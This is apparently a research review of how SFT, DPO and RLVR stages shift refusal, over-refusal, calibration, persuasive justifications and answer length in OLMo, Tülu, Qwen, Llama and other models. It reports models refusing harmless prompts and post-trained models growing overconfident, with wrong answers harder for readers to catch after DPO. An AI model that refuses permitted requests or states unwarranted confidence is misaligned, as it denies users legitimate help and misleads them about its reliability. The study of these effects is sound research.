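The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning for instruction following cut the unsafe rate from the base model's 39.0 percent to 10.3 percent, while reinforcement learning on general chat raised it to 55.7 percent. A model can thus become much safer by this measure without SFT. The lower rate does not establish that the instruction-following model refuses, since unhelpful answers also count as safe.

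### Six branches with different last pretraining data

In both lineages refusal or safety slipped after SFT, and a stage comparison assigns the slip to DPO. Lu and colleagues tested whether its size was really decided at that stage. They took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens from one source:

- educational web pages
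- a second, differently filtered web collection
- discussions of values and of how models should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through identical SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, and identical DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset scored by AI. The researchers ran SFT and DPO with three random seeds per branch. They call the refusal lost after SFT erosion:

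$$E(c) = R(\text{SFT}_c) - R(\text{DPO}_c)$$

R is the share of harmful prompts that branch c refuses, averaged over three benchmarks after removing prompts that also appear in the safety text. A control run went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

| Last pretraining data | Refusal after SFT (%) | Lost during DPO (points) | Refusal after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 87.6 | 37.8 | 49.8 |
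| Web pages | 89.5 | 32.2 | 57.3 |
| Safety text | 88.2 | 24.0 | 64.2 |

The web and safety branches used the same DPO recipe, but DPO lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. After SFT, the two refused about equally often, with the web branch slightly ahead. After DPO, the safety branch's refusal rate was 7 points higher. The 8-point difference in erosion came from text the models were trained on before SFT, whose effect on the refusal rate appeared only after DPO. An outside researcher with only the SFT and DPO checkpoints could easily conclude, wrongly, that one developer had used a gentler form of DPO.

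An F statistic compares all six branches by dividing the variation between them by the variation between seeds within a branch, so a larger value means the branches differ more clearly. F was 3.3 after SFT and 16.4 after DPO. With six branches and three seeds each, 3.3 is just above the usual threshold for significance (about 3.1), so the branches were similar after SFT but perhaps not quite identical. This does little to weaken the main comparison, because the safety branch started lower and finished higher.

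The order of the data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the safety text and the second web collection, in opposite orders. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the branch that ended with the safety text lost 34.8 points at DPO, while the branch that began with it lost 50.7.

The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with RLVR on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches reached about 59 percent accuracy on the task, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. Arithmetic has nothing to do with refusing, so a training stage can erode refusal even without data that discourage it.

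We don't know what the safety text changed. DPO moved the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount in the one pair of runs examined, and the refusal direction did not cleanly separate the branches. The text's content can't be the whole explanation. The branch with synthetic educational text ended up statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch, while the branch with text on values and model behavior, which contained more explicit refusals, gained little. The branches may have refused the same prompts by different margins. Yao and colleagues found such hidden margins in multiple-choice answers, but nobody has measured them here.

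The result may not carry over to released models. The advantage in erosion shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the 500 million tokens came after 504 billion others, and to about 0.5 after 4 trillion, as the added text fell from 1 percent of earlier training to about 0.01 percent. OLMo 2's mid-training is proportionally much larger, at 5 to 10 percent of the computation, so its contents could plausibly affect what DPO does later. However, it is a varied mixture rather than a block of safety text, and no one has tested whether it has this effect.

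The amount of pretraining affected refusal more than the choice of text did. After the same SFT and DPO, the web branch that started from 4 trillion tokens refused about 85 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 57 percent for the one that started from 49 billion. The two averages handle overlapping prompts slightly differently, but the effect is too small to explain the gap.

### What DPO does to over-refusal

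After DPO, the safety branch also refused harmless prompts designed to look dangerous more often than the web branch did. A harm classifier found at most a weak difference between the two branches' responses. The safety text had preserved a general tendency to refuse, but there was little sign that it had improved the model's judgment about what to refuse.

Zbib and colleagues saw the same coupling in Arabic. They gave five models a round of SFT and then a round of DPO, and measured both rates on 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. The models had already been through their developers' full post-training, so these rounds came on top of it. The table gives B, then H, for the four models measured directly at every point.

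| Model | As released: B / H (%) | After SFT: B / H (%) | After DPO: B / H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |

With the same preference data, DPO made both Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests and made Llama refuse more. B and H moved in the same direction in all four models, as we would expect if DPO mostly shifts the threshold for refusing and leaves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones largely unchanged.

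The mix of SFT data largely determined how often the models refused harmless requests. When every training example was a refusal, Llama refused all harmless requests after 10 steps. The Llama checkpoint in the table was trained on 95 percent helpful answers and 5 percent refusals, and it refused 22 percent of harmless requests.

The DPO data came in two versions. In both, half the pairs preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. The other half covered harmless requests, where the first version preferred the better of two helpful answers and the second preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The choice of pairs affected over-refusal much less than the choice of model did, although the second version ought to reduce it directly. With comparable settings, ALLaM's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 16.5 to 17.3 percent with the first version and fell to 16.3 with the second. Llama's rate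 ended higher with the second version (31.3 percent) than with the first (28.3 percent), the opposite of the intended effect.

These rates depend on an automatic judge that agreed with human labels on 89 percent of 300 audited responses, and the DPO runs all used one seed. Llama's refusal rate nevertheless rose consistently. Zbib and colleagues ran DPO on Llama six times, using three file orders for each version of the pairs. Llama refused 28 to 32 percent of harmless requests after five of the runs and 75 percent after the sixth.

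## Calibration: how confidence and accuracy part across stages

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident, it is right 80 percent of the time. Post-training usually makes a model much more confident but only slightly more accurate. The stage at which confidence and accuracy diverge depends on the model lineage and on how confidence is defined.

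### Computing the calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers in all M bins, and acc and conf are a bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Here are 20 invented answers in three bins:

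| Mean confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is (5 × 0 + 5 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.175. No bin is underconfident, so the ECE equals the mean confidence (0.825) minus the accuracy (0.65). For models with no underconfident bins, a training stage raises the ECE only if it increases mean confidence more than accuracy.

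A low ECE does not make the confidence informative. If the model had reported 0.65 for all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two companion measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The constant model has a better Brier score than the model in the table (0.228 against 0.266), but its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.55 for the model in the table.

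### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers can read the probability a model gives each answer letter on a multiple-choice question. This method is precise and takes little compute, but a base model may not start its reply with a letter. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that base models put little probability on any letter and looked underconfident when the prompt contained no example questions, but were well calibrated when it contained five. A comparison that gives the base model no examples can therefore exaggerate how much confidence post-training added.

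Researchers can measure a model's confidence on open questions by how well its repeated answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

The model can also state its confidence, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "somewhat high". Ordinary users see only this kind.

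A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models on MMLU. The ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 when confidence was measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, and between 0.17 and 0.52 when the models had to state it as a percentage. The claim that base models are well calibrated is therefore true of their answer-letter probabilities but not of the percentages they state.

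### What base and final models can show

Early work measured calibration using answer probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-trained ones were overconfident. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) documented a similar loss of calibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base and instruct versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The ECE was at most 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the instruct models, while accuracy changed by three points or less. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent.

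This study and the one by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only endpoints, so their results can't show which stage caused the loss or whether a later stage undid part of it.

Hu and colleagues also merged the weights of each pair. In its simplest form, the merged model is

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

though their main results use a spherical version of the formula. For Llama 3.1 8B, a merge at λ = 0.9 scored 51.0 percent on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and the instruct model scored 50.7. The ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074. Going a tenth of the way back to the base model thus removed more than half of the error at no cost in accuracy, so this model did not need its overconfidence to perform well. But a merge at λ = 0.5 is not the model halfway through post-training, and a series of merges can't replace the missing checkpoints.

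### Measurements at each stage

Few developers measure calibration at any stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including OLMo 3 and Llama 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence on individual stages comes from outside researchers, and much of it concerns older lineages.

He et al. tracked two model lineages on MMLU. In AlpacaFarm, which starts from the first Llama 7B model, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer rose during SFT and again during PPO. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, that probability stayed level during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint was the only post-trained model they tested that kept its base model's calibration.

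Nakkiran and colleagues tested SFT and DPO checkpoints trained from the same Mistral base, using agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the SFT and base models were better calibrated. In this lineage, most of the loss of calibration therefore occurs at the DPO stage for two kinds of confidence.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers both Zephyr and Tülu 3 8B and reports that the probabilities of the first response token became more concentrated at every stage, including SFT and RLVR. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that Zephyr's confidence stayed level at the SFT stage. However, the first token also reflects how a model tends to open a reply, and SFT can make the opening more predictable without making the model more confident in its answer. More concentrated probabilities also aren't miscalibrated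 if accuracy rises to match. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence of a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. They found that OLMo 2's answers became firmer at every stage, with almost no gain in MMLU accuracy.

| Lineage and study | Measure | SFT | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, He and colleagues | Probability of the chosen option | Rises | Rises (PPO) | No such stage |
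| Zephyr, He and colleagues | Probability of the chosen option | Level | Rises sharply | No such stage |
| Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO, Nakkiran and colleagues | Calibration error of sampled answers | Lower than after DPO | Rises | No such stage |
| Tülu 3 8B, *The Alignment Paradox* | Concentration of first-token probabilities | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured calibration error late in two open lineages in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. On a mix of general, medical and elementary science questions, the ECE was 0.195 for Tülu 3 8B and 0.156 for OLMo 2 7B, and both models answered about 62 percent correctly. They call both DPO models, but the Tülu download they name is the final model in Kou and colleagues' list of checkpoints, so its error includes any effect of RLVR.

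The confidence a model expresses in words may not follow its probabilities. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores how well the hedging in a model's answers matches its internal uncertainty, with higher scores for a closer match. Tülu 3 8B averaged 0.40 over ten datasets both after SFT and after DPO, but between those stages its score fell from 0.45 to 0.28 on MMLU and rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on SciQ, a set of science questions.

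### Whether readers can spot the wrong answers

Users often judge an answer by its explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones when given the model's justification. The study tested the stages of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3.1 8B, an update of Tülu 3 with a newer reinforcement learning stage.

The raters were three small commercial language models. They judged each answer first without its justification and then with it. The score is the raters' accuracy in the second round, averaged over four groups of answers:

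$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

The four groups are wrong answers that raters accepted in the first round (FP), wrong answers they rejected (TN), right answers they rejected (FN) and right answers they accepted (TP). Equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by accepting everything, and a score of 0.5 is chance. In a check with 19 students and 40 competition mathematics problems, the raters agreed moderately with the students (Cohen's κ of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

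For Tülu 3.1 8B, the last two columns are averages of the published scores, one over the two groups of wrong answers and the other over the two groups of right answers.

| Test and checkpoint | Model's accuracy (%) | Score | Raters' accuracy on wrong answers | Raters' accuracy on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, base | 32.4 | 0.737 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K, SFT | 65.9 | 0.854 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
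| GSM8K, DPO | 82.2 | 0.823 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K, final | 88.2 | 0.839 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, base | 41.5 | 0.557 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| MMLU, SFT | 60.4 | 0.624 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| MMLU, DPO | 63.8 | 0.649 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMLU, final | 62.8 | 0.648 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rises at SFT and falls at DPO, while on MMLU it rises at both stages. The last two columns show that on both tests, DPO nevertheless made raters more likely to accept right answers and less likely to catch wrong ones. The first change was larger than the second on MMLU and smaller on GSM8K. Both changes appear at DPO in both lineages on all four tests for which Zhu and colleagues give these figures.

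Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes every justification more fluent, which removes cues that would expose a mistake. The fall on GSM8K may have another cause. The share of wrong answers dropped from 34 to 18 percent at DPO, and the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot however they were written. Each test used only 200 questions, so few wrong answers remained. Scoring the SFT and DPO checkpoints only on questions that both get wrong would help separate the two explanations.

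Adding hedges based on the model's own confidence made little difference. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain, trying every cutoff from none of the answers to all of them. The best cutoff usually improved the score by less than 0.02, and it often meant hedging every answer or none. The confidence measures did not identify wrong answers well enough for the hedges to help.

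### Confident text or a sharpening objective

SFT could teach overconfidence by example, since the model imitates the tone of its training responses. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for such examples in the training data of OLMo and Tülu 3 models (*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*). For each confidence figure that a model stated, they retrieved training texts similar to the question and answer, and others similar to the request for a confidence figure. They estimated each text's influence from how closely its gradient matched that of the model's statement, then compared the two sets. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the texts similar to the question and answer were more influential 1.42 times as often as they were less influential. In the 13B model, that ratio was only 0.78.

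The larger model may therefore have partly learned how people talk about confidence, regardless of the subject. The evidence is suggestive at best, because gradient similarity is a noisy predictor of what would happen if the texts were removed. Post-training stages also shifted the ratio in opposite directions in different models.

A more direct test is to change the SFT data while keeping the base model and loss fixed. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) does this, and also varies the loss through label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the other tokens.

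| Base model | Before SFT | SFT on Alpaca | SFT on OpenHermes | Alpaca, smoothing 0.1 | OpenHermes, smoothing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.253 | 0.476 | 0.310 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.110 |

For Llama, the choice of dataset changed the expected calibration error (ECE) after SFT by 0.17, and a small change to the loss brought ECE below the base model's level with either dataset. Mistral's ECE hardly changed in any condition, much as Zephyr's confidence stayed level at SFT. Calibration after SFT therefore depends on the base model as well as the data and the loss. Accuracy in these runs was only 11 to 16 percent, so the effects may differ in size on easier tests.

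Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the loss matters. Suppose a model gives its favored answer a probability q on questions where that answer is right a fraction a of the time. The part of the imitation loss that depends on q is

$$-a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = a. An overconfident model could reduce its loss by lowering q, and they argue that training finds such improvements when the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left, but the claim that training finds the improvements is an assumption. Reasoning step by step breaks the condition, and base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were indeed poorly calibrated.

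DPO has no such balance point. Suppose the SFT model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.6, the answer is right 60 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the preference pairs favor it. The formula for DPO's best fit, used earlier for capitulation, gives

$$\text{odds}_\theta=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds are about 86 to 1, so the model gives that answer 99 percent of the time. It ends up badly overconfident even though the starting model and the pairs were both calibrated. As with capitulation, only the direction of the prediction is reliable. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that a preference for one response over another grows too strong and carries over to answer options.

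He et al. came closest to testing the effect of the training objective separately. They trained the original Llama 7B on a simple task, choosing the option that contains a given word, and then measured its calibration on MMLU. Runs that trained only the layout of the answer left calibration close to the base model's. Runs that trained the choice itself made the model overconfident with either SFT or DPO, and more so with DPO.

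This result is consistent with the argument from the imitation loss, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in training. A model that learns to be certain on an easy task can remain certain on a hard one. Xiao and colleagues instead trained the late Tülu and OLMo models to imitate the correct letters for 3,000 real exam questions. On further questions from the same sources, Tülu's ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024 and OLMo's from 0.156 to 0.054, and accuracy rose slightly. The effect of SFT on calibration therefore seems to depend on how closely its data resemble the test questions, and can't be reliably predicted from the stage's name.

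### Rewards for guessing and the chat format

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives zero reward to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) made this point about benchmarks in general. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models with stronger RLVR training attempted far more factual questions.

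The same reward favors repeating one answer. Suppose one answer is right 60 percent of the time and its only rival 40 percent. A model that always gives the first answer earns the reward 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a model that gives each answer as often as it is right. Maximizing the reward therefore pushes agreement among samples toward 100 percent. Stated confidence has no effect on the reward, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in the objective pushes down confident errors.

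*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that average confidence climbed during one RLVR run on Qwen3 8B and that calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362. RLVR can also reduce calibration error if accuracy improves enough. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used two different rewards to continue training OLMo 2 7B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts.

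| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy on other tests (%) | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.4 | 0.79 | 47.8 | 0.48 |
| Reward for correctness only | 61.7 | 0.38 | 50.8 | 0.48 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 61.3 | 0.09 | 49.3 | 0.20 |

Adding accuracy and ECE, as in the invented example, suggests that mean confidence was about 95 percent before training and nearly 100 percent after training for correctness alone. ECE halved because the model learned to answer the questions, while its confidence could hardly rise. The model was already overconfident before training, and this reward did nothing to correct that. Scoring calibration as well removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The two runs share a starting model and questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward, but it doesn't show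 where OLMo 2 first became overconfident.

Of the possible causes of miscalibration, the chat format is the easiest to test because it requires no training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each instruct model with and without its chat template and compared both with the base model. On average, post-training raised the ECE of the answer probabilities by 0.131 in plain text, and the template added another 0.027. The template accounts for about a sixth of the total increase, so the trained weights are the main cause. The researchers also asked the models whether a given answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". On this measure, the template lowered the error in three of the six instruct models.

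Confidence depends more on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely each answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. If the models had been deferring to the user, confidence would have been higher for answers in the user's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn also reduced calibration error without any retraining. They tested only released chat models, but the same prompts would work on Tülu's and OLMo's SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints and could show at which stage the difference appears.

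## Verbosity and writing habits

Response length is easy to measure across checkpoints because it requires no judge model or answer key. Models trained with DPO have a reputation for long-winded answers, and public checkpoints partly support this. But SFT sets a baseline length before DPO begins, and the change measured at any stage depends heavily on the test prompts and the output token limit.

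### Answer length at each stage

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3 model on school mathematics and counted the characters in its answers to 50 test questions. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built two Cantonese reasoning models from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. They first trained the base models on more text, then added the weight difference between Qwen's own chat and base models. This "merged" checkpoint could follow instructions without further training. They then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR, and counted reasoning tokens on eight test prompts after each stage. They also give the ratio of reasoning length to answer length, so we can roughly calculate the answer lengths.

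| Model and measure | Before SFT | SFT | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, characters per answer | 289 | 426 | 446 | No such stage |
| CantoneseLLM 8B, reasoning tokens | 468 | 26 | 332 | 232 |
| CantoneseLLM 8B, answer tokens (calculated) | about 140 | about 130 | about 260 | about 210 |
| CantoneseLLM 30B, reasoning tokens | 1,442 | 158 | 322 | 155 |
| CantoneseLLM 30B, answer tokens (calculated) | about 250 | about 160 | about 260 | about 110 |

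SFT moved the models toward their training examples, lengthening the Llama model's answers and shortening the Cantonese models' reasoning. The Llama model's training responses averaged 457 characters. The developers removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B Cantonese model's SFT examples so that it could also answer without reasoning, and after SFT most of its outputs had none. The 30B model kept its reasoning but was trained on short Cantonese traces, which averaged 138 tokens in the translation data and 699 in the rest.

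The results for OLMo 3 Instruct are similar. Its SFT stage starts from a checkpoint that Ai2 had trained on long reasoning traces, but Ettinger and colleagues found that the resulting model gave succinct answers with no remnants of the traces. Starting from that checkpoint hardly changed the average response length.

However, eight prompts are a narrow test. The 8B Cantonese SFT checkpoint averaged 26 reasoning tokens on those eight and 437 on 60,850 prompts from the SFT data. The median was zero in both tests. Half of the samples in the larger test probably came with an instruction to be extremely detailed, which would explain part of the gap between the averages.

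The token limit can affect average response length even more than the prompts do. On a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, the 30B SFT checkpoint wrote 133 million tokens in 31,126 responses, or about 4,270 per response. A quarter of the responses hit the 16,384-token limit because the model kept repeating the same doubts. Those responses account for about 95 percent of the tokens, so halving the limit would have nearly halved the mean. DPO reduced the share of responses that hit the limit from 24.9 to 12.5 percent. It therefore almost certainly shortened the average benchmark response, even though it doubled the length of the reasoning on the eight test prompts.

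Reinforcement learning has no consistent effect on length either. RLVR shortened the Cantonese models' reasoning, while OLMo 3 Think 7B's outputs became slightly shorter and then slowly grew longer. Ettinger and colleagues think the change was small because SFT and DPO had already trained the model to write traces of up to 32,000 tokens. For the Instruct models, they limited responses during reinforcement learning to about 8,000 tokens at 7B and 16,000 at 32B. Swapping the two limits barely affected benchmark scores, but the models behaved worse when the developers tested them by hand.

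### Longer chosen responses

Preference tuning can lengthen answers through its data. Ettinger and colleagues observe that chosen responses are often much longer than rejected ones. Judge models such as GPT-4.1 tend to prefer longer responses, and delta-learning pairs have the same bias because larger models write more.

The OLMo 3 developers accepted this bias for reasoning tasks, where longer outputs help, but not for everyday chat. In the chat and multi-turn parts of the Instruct preference data, they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They also tried several other cutoffs, took the best checkpoint for each length budget, and chose among these by trying the models out and weighing performance against length.

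The answer length of the released Instruct DPO checkpoint is therefore partly a design decision. Comparing this checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint would probably understate how much DPO on unfiltered pairs lengthens answers.

### How DPO can go beyond its examples

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on two datasets, one of helpful and harmless dialogue and one of Reddit summaries, and sampled 256 answers from each model. On average, the answers were significantly longer than both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the models did more than copy the length of the chosen ones. The gap was larger with a smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model.

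Part of the explanation is that the log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The total log-probability rises by 3 for the chosen response and by 1 for the rejected one. This difference of 2 lowers the loss, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

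A model can widen the log-probability gap between a longer chosen response and a shorter rejected one by becoming less likely to stop. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the model has a 0.5 percent chance of stopping at each token, which gives an average length of 200 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length to 400 and raises the log-probability of each token that continues the response by about 0.0025. The chosen response has 200 more of these tokens, so the gap grows by 0.5. (The token that ends the response becomes less likely by the same factor in both, so it doesn't affect the gap.) Reducing the chance of stopping further would widen the gap again, even though the average response is already longer than both examples. Under SFT on the same chosen response, the chance of stopping would settle at 1 in 300.

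Tülu 3's length-normalized DPO uses the average per token instead of the sum. In the first example, both averages are 0.01 and the gap is zero. In the second, the gap still grows by about 0.005 because the less likely end token makes up a hundredth of the short response's average but only a three-hundredth of the long one's. Normalized losses use a larger β to compensate for the smaller numbers. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a β of 5 for DPO on OLMo 2 7B, while Raghavendra and colleagues used 0.1 with the ordinary sum. With these values, halving the chance of stopping adds 0.023 to the quantity inside σ under the normalized loss and 0.05 under the ordinary one. Dividing by length weakens the push toward longer answers but does not remove it when the chosen responses are longer.

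Park and colleagues used a different remedy, a term for the difference in length. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the objective, to be maximized for each pair, as

$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m+\alpha\,(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)$$

where m is the ordinary gap between the two log-ratios and α sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen response is longer, the second term is positive. The loss then treats the preference as partly explained by length, and the pair changes the weights less. With this correction, the answers in Park and colleagues' experiments still became slightly longer but stayed much closer to the SFT model's.

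When the chosen response is the shorter one, the effect reverses, and the model widens the gap by stopping sooner. Because the sum over tokens amplifies any length difference in the pairs, the effects of the data and the objective are hard to separate. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a version of DPO designed to be less sensitive to length produced responses 7.8 to 37.9 percent shorter on average than ordinary DPO did, which gives a rough idea of how much the objective contributes.

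How much preference tuning lengthens answers also depends on the starting checkpoint. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, preference tuning after 1,000 SFT examples added only about 20 characters to the average answer. When they skipped SFT and ran DPO on the base model with 10,000 pairs, the average rose from 289 to 568 characters, well above the training data's 457. The extra text was often rambling. In one published example, the model repeats a line about the price of boots and heels until the response ends. GPT-4o had scored the pairs on correctness and format, so nobody had deliberately favored length. The team suggests that SFT brings the model close to the required format, so DPO has to change it less. With only 50 questions, the small increase after SFT is uncertain, but the increase without SFT is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

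### Pairs selected for length

Cheng and colleagues required the final answer in each chosen response to be longer than the one in the rejected response. In most preference datasets, longer chosen responses are a side effect of how the developers judged them. For each prompt, the SFT checkpoint wrote four candidate responses, two of them under an instruction to be extremely detailed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the candidates, and a composite score combined its ratings with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The chosen response was the highest-scoring eligible candidate that met the length requirement, and nothing in the procedure rewarded following the user's instructions.

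The judge did not favor the detailed answers. For the 8B model, candidates written without the extra instruction won on 54.2 percent of prompts and the detailed ones on 19.9 percent. The preference for length therefore came more from the selection rule than from the judge.

Each benchmark prompt included an instruction to return only the letter of the answer. The merged checkpoint did so 99 percent of the time, the SFT checkpoint 70 percent and the DPO checkpoint 10 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop at DPO to the selection rule. This is plausible, since a model trained to favor the longer of two answers will tend to add text to a single letter. The rule can't explain the 29-point drop at SFT, which happened before the team built any preference pairs.

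They also ran each stage only once per model size, and they did not run DPO on pairs selected without the length condition. Other features of the pairs, such as the preference for complete reasoning, could therefore have contributed to the 60-point drop. Selecting new pairs without the length condition and rerunning DPO would show how much of the drop came from that condition. This would take little compute, because the four candidates for each prompt already exist and DPO on the 8B model took only 14 GPU-hours.

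The lost format also distorted the benchmark scores. The scoring program looks for the answer letter at the start of the response, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model begins with an explanation. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 after DPO, but 29 of its responses did not start with an answer letter, so the drop may not mean that the model lost legal knowledge.

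### Habits that depend on the prompt

Some writing habits appear only with certain kinds of prompts. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such habits in Tülu 3 to its SFT data. That data combines separate datasets, each meant to teach one skill. Within a dataset, a style of prompt often happens to occur with a particular style of response, and the model learns the connection.

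Murray and colleagues' clearest example is the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 tends to add to its solutions to math problems with two numbered parts. More than 100,000 SFT examples have that structure, and 93 percent of them contain the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained models on different amounts of this data, with and without the phrase. Models whose SFT data lacked the phrase never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. Adding more of the same problems without the phrase made models use it less often. Most work on length lacks this kind of controlled test, which varies the data while keeping the training objective fixed.

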